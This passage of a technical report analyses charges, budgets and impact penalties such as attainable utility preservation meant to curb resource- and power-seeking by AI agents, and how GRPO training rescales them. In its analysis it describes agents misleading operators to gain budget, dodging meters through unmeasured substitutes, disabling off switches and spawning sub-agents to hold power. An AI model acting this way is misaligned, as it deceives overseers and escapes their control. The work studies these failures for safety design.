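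The method also relies on the agent taking the price as given. During training, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues don't let the agent's behaviour move the price, so the agent gets no practice at influencing it. An agent that foresaw the price adjustments might use less of the resource than it wanted for a while, to bring the price down before a task where it needed a lot.

### What a larger budget is worth

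When the budget is binding, so that the agent would do better with more, the best λ in the Lagrangian is the budget's shadow price. Consistent with this, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found that average prices were higher for requirements that were harder to meet. The budget limits how much the agent uses but does not make further units less useful to it.

For repeated attempts at a task worth 1, with k = 0.5, the gains are:

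| Budget in units | Shadow price per unit | Gain from one more unit | Gain from removing the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 3.2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.007 |

The tighter the budget, the more the agent would gain from loosening it. If the task is worth 100, every gain in the table is a hundred times as large. The shadow price can also understate what the agent would gain from several more units. If a task needs twenty units, an agent with a strict budget of fifteen gains nothing from one more unit but gains the whole value of the task from five more.

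Whether the agent has a reason to seek a larger budget depends on how the designer writes the limit. If the limit is the fixed number 3.2, a policy that uses four units violates it no matter who approves. If the limit is whatever balance the operator has put in the agent's account, a policy that gets the operator to add a unit satisfies the constraint and gains 0.08. The agent would then give up any amount of task reward less than 0.08 to persuade, or mislead, the operator into adding one. Saving a unit on one part of the job also gains 0.08, because the agent can use that unit for another attempt.

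With a linear charge of 0.1 per unit, the same agent buys 3.2 units and does not want more at that price. It would still gain from an uncharged unit, because it could then buy one unit fewer and save 0.1. At a charge of 0.5 it buys nothing, and an uncharged unit is worth 0.39 to it, the same as a first unit is worth to an agent with a budget of zero.

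## What the charge counts: resources, substitutes and power itself

A charge applies only to what the designer measures, so an agent can avoid it by using an unmeasured resource that does the same job, as Sonthalia and colleagues' agents did with GPU time.

Suppose an agent can do its computing in two places. Each unit of cloud compute carries a charge of c. A slower local machine carries no charge, but the delay lowers the agent's reward by 0.1 per unit. The task is worth 1, and enough computing for n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−0.5n). If the agent uses x units in the cloud and y on the local machine, the effect of the charge depends on how the two combine:

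- Perfect substitutes: n = x + y, so either input can fully replace the other.
- Partial substitutes: n = (√x + √y)²/2, so the agent can do without one input but works better with some of each.
- Inputs needed together, or complements: n = 2 × the smaller of x and y, so extra units of one are useless without the other.

In all three cases, one unit of each input is enough for two attempts. Each cell gives the cloud units, the local units and the chance of success.

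| Charge c | Perfect substitutes | Partial substitutes | Needed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 3.4, 0, 82% | 1.8, 1.5, 81% | 1.7, 1.7, 81% |
| 0.2 | 0, 3.2, 80% | 0.6, 2.3, 73% | 1.2, 1.2, 70% |
| 0.5 | 0, 3.2, 80% | 0.1, 3.1, 67% | 0.5, 0.5, 40% |
| 1 | 0, 3.2, 80% | 0.03, 3.3, 64% | 0, 0, 0% |

With perfect substitutes, the agent stops buying from the cloud as soon as the charge c passes 0.1, and raising the charge further changes nothing. Without the local machine, a charge of 0.5 would be needed to end its cloud purchases. A designer who looked only at the cloud account would think the charge was five times as effective as expected, although the agent's chance of success had barely changed.

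With partial substitutes, raising the cloud charge c from 0.09 to 1 cuts cloud use by 98% and more than doubles use of the local machine. The chance of success falls to 64%, and no charge on the cloud can lower it below 60%. The charge reduces use of both inputs only when the agent needs them together, and in that case c = 0.9 stops use of both.

A charge therefore works best on an input with no substitute. The designer could also charge for the local machine, and an extra 0.4 per unit there would stop the agent from using it even if cloud compute were unavailable. But this works only for substitutes the designer knows about.

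The problem also arises within a single category. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is charged for the mass of waste it releases. The system prefers a reaction that releases a small mass of mostly toxic waste to one that releases a larger mass of harmless oxygen. Raising the charge doesn't change that preference, though a high enough charge shuts the plant down.

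An agent that pays by a meter also gains from a lower reading, whether or not it has used less.

### Charging for the ability to reach goals

Since no designer can list every substitute, some researchers have proposed charging for what resources provide, which is the ability to achieve goals. The best-known method is attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions that the agent doesn't pursue but could. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and pursued goal i from then on. Doing nothing for one step is the action ∅. The agent's reward at each step is

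R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the task reward.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and an agent that does nothing could reach 4 on one and 6 on the other. It gets a one-time offer of a server that would raise these to 5 and 8. The total change is 3, and dividing it by the scaling term of 10 gives 0.3. At λ = 0.67, the charge for accepting is 0.2. The charge would be the same for money or a local machine that raised the two values equally, so the agent can't lower it by switching between them. Multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by 100 leaves the ratio at 0.3, so their units don't matter. Turner and colleagues say λ can loosely express how wrong the designer thinks the task reward might be.

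AUP charges for losses of ability as well as gains. If selling a server lowered the two values to 3 and 4, the charge would again be 0.2. A designer worried about power might charge only for gains, and one worried about damage might charge only for losses. Turner and colleagues argue against charging only for losses because an agent that is about to be shut down can keep its abilities only by preventing the shutdown. Keeping them counts as a gain relative to doing nothing, so a charge on losses alone would not apply.

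AUP compares the agent's action with a baseline of doing nothing at the current step, so it works like a purchase charge. Once the agent has the server, doing nothing keeps it, so the agent incurs no further charge. A long horizon therefore weakens the charge in the same way.

A more serious weakness of the one-step comparison is that the charge can be tiny when the agent could take the same action one step later. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. At γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at once gives an auxiliary value of 250. Doing nothing gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The change is 1, and at λ = 0.67 the charge is less than 0.003. The same applies to a server that stays on sale, since waiting one step lowers an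 auxiliary value very little. To fix this, Turner and colleagues compare the results several steps ahead, after the agent that did nothing has been shut down.

### A test in small grids

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square in four of them, and for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt in the fifth. Each world offered a side effect that the task reward ignored, such as pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. The researchers subtracted 2 from the agent's performance score for the side effect, but the agent never observed this penalty. They gave the agent 30 auxiliary goals, each assigning a random reward between 0 and 1 to every state, and trained it for 6,000 episodes with λ at 0.67.

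None of the auxiliary goals involved crates or vases, yet five random goals were generally enough for the agent to complete its task without the side effect. Turner and colleagues conclude that the abilities to achieve different goals are correlated, so protecting a few tends to protect others. The version that learned without a model of its world failed in the off-switch world, for the reason just given. Side effects returned in the crate world when λ was small.

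The experiment is better evidence about side effects than about acquisition, because none of the worlds contained a stock of resources to gather. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later applied AUP to large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its task while avoiding many side effects.

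### A charge on power is still a price

In the worlds with a goal square, reaching it ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The change then equals the scaling term, so the penalty is exactly λ and the agent's reward falls from 1 to 1 − λ. Turner and colleagues found that the agent never finished the task when λ was above 1. If the task were worth 10, λ would have to exceed 10 to have that effect. This is the same threshold charge as before, except that it applies to a change in ability instead of a number of units.

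AUP can penalize very large acquisitions less than a per-unit charge does, because an agent's ability to achieve a bounded goal has a ceiling. Suppose an agent without resources can reach half the maximum on every auxiliary goal, and n units close a fraction 1 − e^(−0.5n) of the remaining gap. If the agent gets a one-time offer of as many units as it wants, its penalty for taking n of them is λ(1 − e^(−0.5n)). At λ = 0.67, the penalty is 0.26 for one unit and about 0.67 for either ten or a million. A linear charge of 0.001 per unit would give a penalty of 1,000 for a million units.

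If the task is worth V and benefits from units in the same way, the agent's net gain is

(V − λ)(1 − e^(−0.5n)).

The agent takes nothing when V is below λ and everything on offer when V is above λ, because each further unit then adds more to the task than to the charge. No value of λ leads it to choose a moderate amount.

The designer can improve on this by choosing auxiliary goals that need far more resources than the task. If units close the auxiliary gap only a tenth as fast, with e^(−0.05n) in place of e^(−0.5n), an agent with V = 1 and λ = 0.67 stops at about six units, because further units would add almost nothing to task reward but would still raise the auxiliary values. But the total charge still can't exceed 0.67, so the agent gains from any plan that adds more than that to task reward, however much power the plan takes.

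To rule out such trades, the designer has to rank low impact above the task. Nayebi does this in the weighted sum described earlier, whose low-impact term is a version of AUP.

### Setting the degree of conservatism

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does its task. Lindner and colleagues object that the useful range may be very narrow, so that one reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to doing something unsafe. The agent that takes either nothing or everything is an extreme case with no useful range. Naiff and Goel (2023) add in *Low-impact agency* that a designer may not notice when λ is too low, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that the designer doesn't.

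Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ while the agent works. They replace the auxiliary values with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple rules. The agent pays λ times the total difference between the scores of its action and those of a designated safe action. After each step, λ changes to

λ + η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η is a step size. This closely resembles the adjusting price for a resource budget, with harm in place of use. At α = 0.05, one fully harmful step raises λ by as much as nineteen harmless steps lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average harm is then at most α, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

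The proof divides each other action's gain over the safe action by its penalty before λ is applied. The largest of these ratios is the counterpart of the threshold charge. Once λ reaches it, the agent always takes the safe action. The largest ratio is finite only if every other action has a positive penalty. If a harmful action gets the same scores as the safe one, its penalty is zero and no λ deters it, so the agent can still exploit whatever the overseers fail to measure.

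Overman and Bayati compared AUP at a fixed λ of 0.2 with their version, which adjusts λ, in a test where an agent crossed a grid and harmed any animals on the squares it entered. Animals were common in summer and rare in winter. Both versions did harm on about 23% of steps, but the adjusting version earned a total reward of 70, against 62 for the fixed one. In a 70-step winter run, the fixed version waited 33 steps in a row and visited 19 squares, while the adjusting version visited 36. The adjusting version did more harm in that run (55 against 19) but less in a summer run (61 against 88).

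This method can respond to harm only after observing it. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is better suited to controlling a long-run rate of harm than to preventing very rare catastrophes. If an agent seized a dangerous amount of power just once, λ would adjust too late to prevent it.

### Which baseline?

Every simple baseline creates some unwanted incentive. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it is charged for changes it didn't cause, including those other people made, and has a reason to reverse them. If it compares the world with how things would have gone without its actions, it has a reason to undo its own work. In the conveyor-belt world, such an agent might save the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Under this baseline the charge applies for as long as the difference lasts, much like a holding charge. An agent with resources left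 over has a similar reason to get rid of them.

Turner and colleagues chose the step-by-step baseline to remove the reason to undo work, but Lindner and colleagues point out that undoing is sometimes desirable. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it, or the wind may knock over a vase. The step-by-step baseline penalizes the agent for the likely breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty.

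Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving on a highway does nothing, it probably crashes and loses most of its abilities. Steering preserves them, so AUP treats steering as a large gain in power. If the auxiliary values total 1 after a crash and 100 after steering, the charge is 99λ. The designer could instead use a policy known to be safe as the baseline, but Lindner and colleagues note that experts would have to design it, which isn't always feasible.

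Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent compares a whole plan over a limited period with doing nothing for that period. Closing the door then counts in the agent's favour, but the agent has no reason to reverse something it did years ago that people now rely on. Overman and Bayati's results suggest that the choice of baseline may matter less if λ adjusts. In a software-repair test with a 10% target, four ways of choosing the safe action gave harm rates between 9.8% and 11.1%. These figures don't show how much useful work each baseline allows, and the guarantee still assumes that the safe action does no harm.

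### Which goals, and whose power?

The auxiliary goals determine what counts as power. Random goals worked in the grids, where nearly every goal depends on being able to move around. Lindner and colleagues doubt that random goals are enough in general, because a measure of change has to reflect which changes people care about. Otherwise, an agent that found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air would have a reason not to use it. They grant that AUP lets a designer put such values into the auxiliary goals, but the designer then has to specify them correctly, which is the difficulty AUP was meant to avoid.

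The auxiliary goals may not have to be so accurate to limit acquisition. They only have to benefit from the same resources as the task, and money or compute helps with many goals. POWER in the earlier theorems averages over reward functions for a similar reason. But a resource that helps with the task and with none of the auxiliary goals carries no charge, so it is an unmetered substitute like the local machine.

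AUP also measures only what the agent could achieve. Naiff and Goel note that if the agent created a separate agent, the new agent could hold power without adding to the charge, much as splitting holdings reduces a quadratic charge. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that the options AUP protects are the agent's own, and instead requires the agent to avoid harming others before it pursues its objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures humans' power as their ability to attain a wide range of goals. An agent judged by that measure would have no reason to avoid a resource just for being powerful, but would have a reason not to take one that people needed.

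## What training does with a charge

Most of the results so far describe optimal agents, but developers of language-model agents have no reliable way to find optimal policies. They have the model attempt a task several times, score the attempts, and adjust its parameters to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. A charge lowers some of those scores. The model usually doesn't observe the scores, and nobody needs to compute them after training ends.

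Turner, who led the work on the best-known power-seeking theorems, later warned against treating a reward function as a statement of an agent's goal. On Turner's account, reward often works more like a learning rate for each example. It sets how strongly training reinforces whatever process in the model produced the behaviour, and the trained model need not have the goal of maximising reward or avoiding the charge.

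Suppose developers train the programming agent at a charge of 0.05 per unit until it always answers at once. It may have learned to weigh the charge for compute against success, never to run tests, or to avoid one particular seller of compute. All of these earn the same reward in training, but they lead to different behaviour later. If a task is worth 100, an agent that weighs the charge buys the ten units, while one that learned never to run tests still answers at once. If a new seller appears, an agent that only learned to avoid the old one may start buying.

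The warning applies equally to the worry behind the charge, since a trained model won't necessarily seek resources just because they would have raised its reward. But training does favour behaviour that scores well, so on tasks like the training tasks, the earlier formulas should still predict which way a charge pushes behaviour. This assumes that the algorithm preserves the charge's intended size, which one widely used algorithm often fails to do.

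### Dividing by the spread

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has a model write several answers to one prompt and gives answer i an advantage of

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / (spread + ε).

Here Rᵢ is the answer's reward, the mean and spread (standard deviation) are those of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

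Suppose all four answers to a prompt are right, and an answer of n tokens earns 1 − cn. If the answers have 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, the mean reward is 1 − 250c and the standard deviation is about 112c. The shortest answer earns 150c more than the mean. Its advantage is that difference divided by the standard deviation, 150c/112c, so c cancels. The four advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for any positive c.

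The constant ε matters only when the charge is so small that the spread is close to ε. When ε is 0.0001, the shortest answer's advantage is 1.33 at a charge of 0.0001 per token and still 0.71 at 0.000001 per token. If the algorithm only subtracted the mean, those advantages would be 0.015 and 0.00015.

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive the same cancellation for a charge on part of each answer. The distortion is easiest to see in a group of two answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that dividing by the spread in such a group keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. Two correct answers of 300 and 301 tokens therefore get advantages of +1 and −1, the same as two correct answers of 300 and 3,000 tokens.

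When every answer in a group is correct, the charge only breaks ties between them, much as it does for an agent that ranks the task first. But the resulting push toward brevity is as large as the push toward correctness in other groups. Because the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt, training on easy prompts can shorten answers to hard ones, where the extra tokens help.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. In the group above, which comes from an easy prompt, writing one token fewer raises an answer's advantage by 1/112, or about 0.009. In a group from a hard prompt, where half the answers are right and the charge is small, the spread is about 0.5, so a right answer's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by 2. Training therefore gives one token on the easy prompt the same weight as about 0.0045 of a right answer on the hard one. If the designer set c at 0.00001,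 the effective charge is about 450 times the intended one.

Arora and Zanette (2025) tested the effect of the division in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*. They trained reasoning models on about 3,200 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem. A wrong answer earned 0, and a right one earned 1 minus a charge of up to α that rose with the answer's length relative to the other right answers. With the division, answers quickly became shorter and accuracy dropped sharply.

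Without the division, higher values of α gave shorter answers and lower accuracy. At α = 0.1, a 7-billion-parameter model used 30% fewer tokens on a standard mathematics test and lost about 1% in accuracy. At α = 0.2, it used 77% fewer tokens on school-level problems than a model trained with no charge, but only 22% fewer on competition problems.

Because α is below 1, a right answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, however long it is. Arora and Zanette prove that the best policy under their reward is therefore always right, provided that every prompt has a right answer and the model can represent any distribution of answers. But in the same experiments, the trained models fell short of that policy, losing more accuracy at α = 0.4 than at lower values. Answers shortened so fast that the model probably couldn't adapt.

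### Groups with right and wrong answers

The size of the charge matters again when a group contains both successes and failures. Suppose the 100-token answer is wrong, the other three are right, and every answer pays c per token. The advantages are:

| Charge per token | Right, 200 tokens | Right, 300 tokens | Right, 400 tokens | Wrong, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
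| 0.0001 | +0.60 | +0.58 | +0.55 | −1.73 |
| 0.001 | +0.85 | +0.57 | +0.28 | −1.70 |
| 0.002 | +1.18 | +0.51 | −0.17 | −1.52 |
| 0.005 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 | 0 |

At a charge of 0.0001 per token, length hardly matters. At 0.005, a wrong answer scores as well as a right one that is 200 tokens longer, because the extra tokens add a total charge of 1.

Dividing by the spread still changes each group's weight. For a group with success rate η and a negligible charge, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives the weight as 1/√(η(1 − η)), which is 2 when half the answers are right and about 4.1 when 15 of 16 are. Within a group, however, the division scales correctness and length by the same factor, so c is still the exchange rate between them.

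*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that when nearly every answer in a group is right, subtracting the mean reward can give longer-than-average right answers negative advantages, because the group's advantages sum to zero. Suppose wrong answers earn 0, right answers earn 1 minus a charge of c per token, and the right answers average 250 tokens. If half of the answers are right, training discourages a right answer of 400 tokens once c exceeds about 0.0018. If 15 of 16 are right, the threshold falls to about 0.0004, and if all are right, any positive charge discourages it.

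*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) argues that wrong answers, which get zero reward under this scheme, lower the length against which the algorithm compares right answers, so right answers are penalized too much. But under the charged objective, a right answer of 250 tokens is worth only 1 − 250c, and its advantage over a wrong answer should reflect that. The objection does apply if the designer wants the charge only to rank right answers against one another.

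Groups in which every answer is wrong cause a more serious problem. If wrong answers are also charged for tokens, c cancels there too, and training pushes the model at full strength toward shorter wrong answers. In the group of two that *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) considers, dividing by the group's spread keeps the advantages at +1 and −1 as the lengths converge, although the paper argues that they grow without limit. The advantage per token of difference does grow, until ε dominates the denominator. The remedy the paper analyses, charging only right answers, still works, because every wrong answer then gets a reward of 0 and an all-wrong group has no effect.

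How often c cancels depends on how accurate the model is. With eight independent answers per prompt, all eight are right 0.4% of the time if each has a 50% chance of being right, 43% at a 90% chance and 92% at a 99% chance. As the model improves, the same value of c therefore has a stronger effect on training, and changing c does less to adjust that effect.

This may explain why the size of the charge, c, can still matter over a whole training run. Chang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO at two charges, 0.0002 and 0.0005 per token. The lower charge gave 4.0% higher accuracy and a 4.4% smaller reduction in length. For their final models they switched to DAPO's training method, which skips groups where the answers are all correct or all incorrect. Skipping these groups keeps the charge adjustable, but also discards the prompts on which the model could most safely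 use fewer tokens.

A charge also has no effect where the model's behaviour doesn't vary. When all the rewards in a group are identical, the advantages are zero, or undefined without ε. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that implementations make no update in that case. If the programming agent buys ten units on every attempt and always succeeds, every attempt earns 1 − 10c. An optimal agent would stop buying above the threshold charge of 0.03, but this one keeps buying at any charge until it happens to try something else.

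### Rewards for using tools

Published results need some care, because a term that mentions tool use may have either sign. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentMath*, trained models to solve competition problems by writing and running code. They describe one part of their reward as encouraging efficient tool use. For a right answer with N code runs, where N is at least one, it adds

min(1, 0.1 + 0.01N).

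The agent receives a fixed bonus of 0.1 for running any code, plus 0.01 per run up to a cap that it reaches at 90 runs. In this report's terms, the bonus per run is a per-unit charge of −0.01.

The effect had the sign that the formula implies. After 100 training steps without the term, a model averaged 5.7 code runs per problem and 60.2% accuracy on two competitions. With the term, it averaged 6.3 runs and 62.6%. Doubling the bonus per run to 0.02 raised the average to 6.6 runs but lowered accuracy to 61.8%. (Luo and colleagues also skip groups that are all right or all wrong, so the size of the bonus doesn't simply cancel.)

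If extra runs did no harm to its answers, an optimal agent would pad every solution with useless code until it reached 90 runs. The trained model added only about half a run. Longer training might have brought it closer to the optimum, but after 100 steps the optimum was a poor predictor of how much the model would use.

Dai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RubricSearch*, did reward agents for using less. Their agents answer questions about images by searching the web, with four attempts per question in training. Among the fully successful attempts at a question, one that uses d units gets a bonus of

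λ × (average use − d) / (highest use − lowest use).

Failed attempts get no bonus, and neither does the only success in a group. The bonus falls linearly with use, like a per-unit charge, but the rate depends on the group. With λ = 0.5, successes that take 2, 4 and 6 turns get +0.25, 0 and −0.25, and so do successes that take 20, 40 and 60. The agent therefore gains nothing if all its attempts become shorter together. Dai and colleagues add the bonus after GRPO has divided by the spread of rewards, so the division doesn't cancel λ.

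They applied one such bonus to turns and another to tool cost, which counts the text queries, image regions and web pages requested. Because the count covers requests inside each call, the agent can't lower it by packing several queries into one call. A 9-billion-parameter model gave these results after 60 updates:

| Weight λ | Turns | Tool cost | MMSearch accuracy | BrowseComp-VL accuracy | MMSearch+ accuracy | Average accuracy |
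|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 81.9% | 55.0% | 28.0% | 55.0% |
| 0.2 | 5.3 | 8.6 | 80.7% | 53.0% | 30.0% | 54.6% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 77.8% | 54.0% | 31.0% | 54.3% |

The highest weight cut turns by 25% and tool cost by 30%, while average accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Accuracy fell by about four points on one test and rose by three on another, but these tests had only 171 and 100 questions, so both changes could be chance. The reductions in use are larger and more consistent, which is good evidence that a relative charge can make a trained agent use less of what the charge counts.

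A third kind of charge applies only above a threshold. In *ToolSearcher*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2026) train agents to find suitable tools in a library of about 16,000, and compare their method with an earlier one, MARAG-R1. The earlier method's reward includes a term that equals 1 up to a reference number of searches, N*, then falls linearly to zero at 2N*.

In the experiments, N* is the number of tools the task needs, which averages about two. When N* is two, a third search lowers the term by 0.5 and a fourth by another 0.5, but further searches don't lower it. After four searches, this term gives the agent no reason to stop before its limit of eight turns. Another part of the reward scores the documents the agent has retrieved, so further searches can still lower the reward if they bring in irrelevant ones. With the same 7-billion-parameter model, MARAG-R1 scored 0.448 and ToolSearcher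 0.513 on a measure that balances missed tools against wrong ones. The methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

### A charge that nobody set

Training can discourage tool calls even when the reward contains no charge. Suppose one attempt makes a single tool call and succeeds, while another makes four calls, perhaps because the early ones failed, and gives a wrong answer. Each attempt ends with one more turn for the answer. A common version of GRPO for agents normalizes rewards by their mean and standard deviation over turns, which gives every turn of the successful attempt an advantage of +1.58 and every turn of the failed one −0.63. If all calls have the same length, their advantages add up to 1.58 − 4 × 0.63, or about −0.95.

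*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) proves that in any group with both successes and failures, tool calls get negative total credit if and only if failed attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones. Agents often retry after an error, and retries are more common in failed attempts, so the condition held in much of the training the paper examined. The algorithm also penalises calls that worked well if the agent made a mistake afterwards.

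The effect on behaviour differed from that of an ordinary per-call charge. As training continued, a 3-billion-parameter model kept calling tools about as often, but a smaller share of its calls ran successfully, and its accuracy fell below that of a model without tools. Correcting the credit, together with two other changes, raised average accuracy by 3.6 points. A designer who adds a charge of c per call may therefore be adding to an existing pressure.

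### Acquisition beyond the priced resource

These experiments mostly measure the resource use that was charged for in the reward. None tests whether a model trained under a charge also acquires less of other things, which matters more for the worry about resource-seeking. An agent that uses tools less may be acquiring more of something else as a substitute.

Chang and colleagues provide the closest evidence, because their charge covers only part of each response. They found that reasoning models usually keep checking after reaching a complete answer, although in one test the first answer matched the final one about 96% of the time. Their reward applies a charge only to this tail of checks, and only when the answer is right. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote about 5,200 tokens per response, with roughly 40% of its reasoning in the tail. After training, it wrote about 2,000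 tokens of reasoning, with 14% in the tail. The uncharged part before the tail also shrank, from about 3,100 tokens to about 1,700.

The uncharged part therefore also shrank, by nearly half. The charge may not have caused this, because the training method separately penalised very long responses, and Arora and Zanette saw answers shorten in training even without a length charge. The model also uses up tokens as it writes them, so the result is little evidence about whether an agent would build up a stock of resources.

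A direct test would train copies of one agent on the same tasks, with some copies facing no charge and others having one of several charges subtracted from their reward for each call to a search service. Another group would face no charge but have a hard cap on calls, set so that they make as many calls as one of the charged groups. Comparing these two groups would separate the effect of the charge from the effect of practice at working with few calls.

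The environment would also offer resources that are not counted in the reward, such as storage, extra account permissions and credits that the agent can save for later tasks. These would replace search calls in some tasks, help without replacing any in others, and be useless in the rest. After training, the researchers would remove the charge and the cap, add resources the agents had never encountered, and count how much each copy takes and how much it still holds at the end.

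An agent that had learned to weigh the charge would take more storage than an uncharged copy where storage replaces calls, at least while it still expected to be charged for them, and about the same amount elsewhere. An agent with a general habit of taking little would take less of everything, including things that would help it. An agent that had only learned to avoid the search service would take no less of anything else. Researchers would need to repeat the test with and without the division by the spread, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether charges have a weak effect or the algorithm had rescaled the charge. They would also need several training runs per condition, since such a habit could easily vary between runs.
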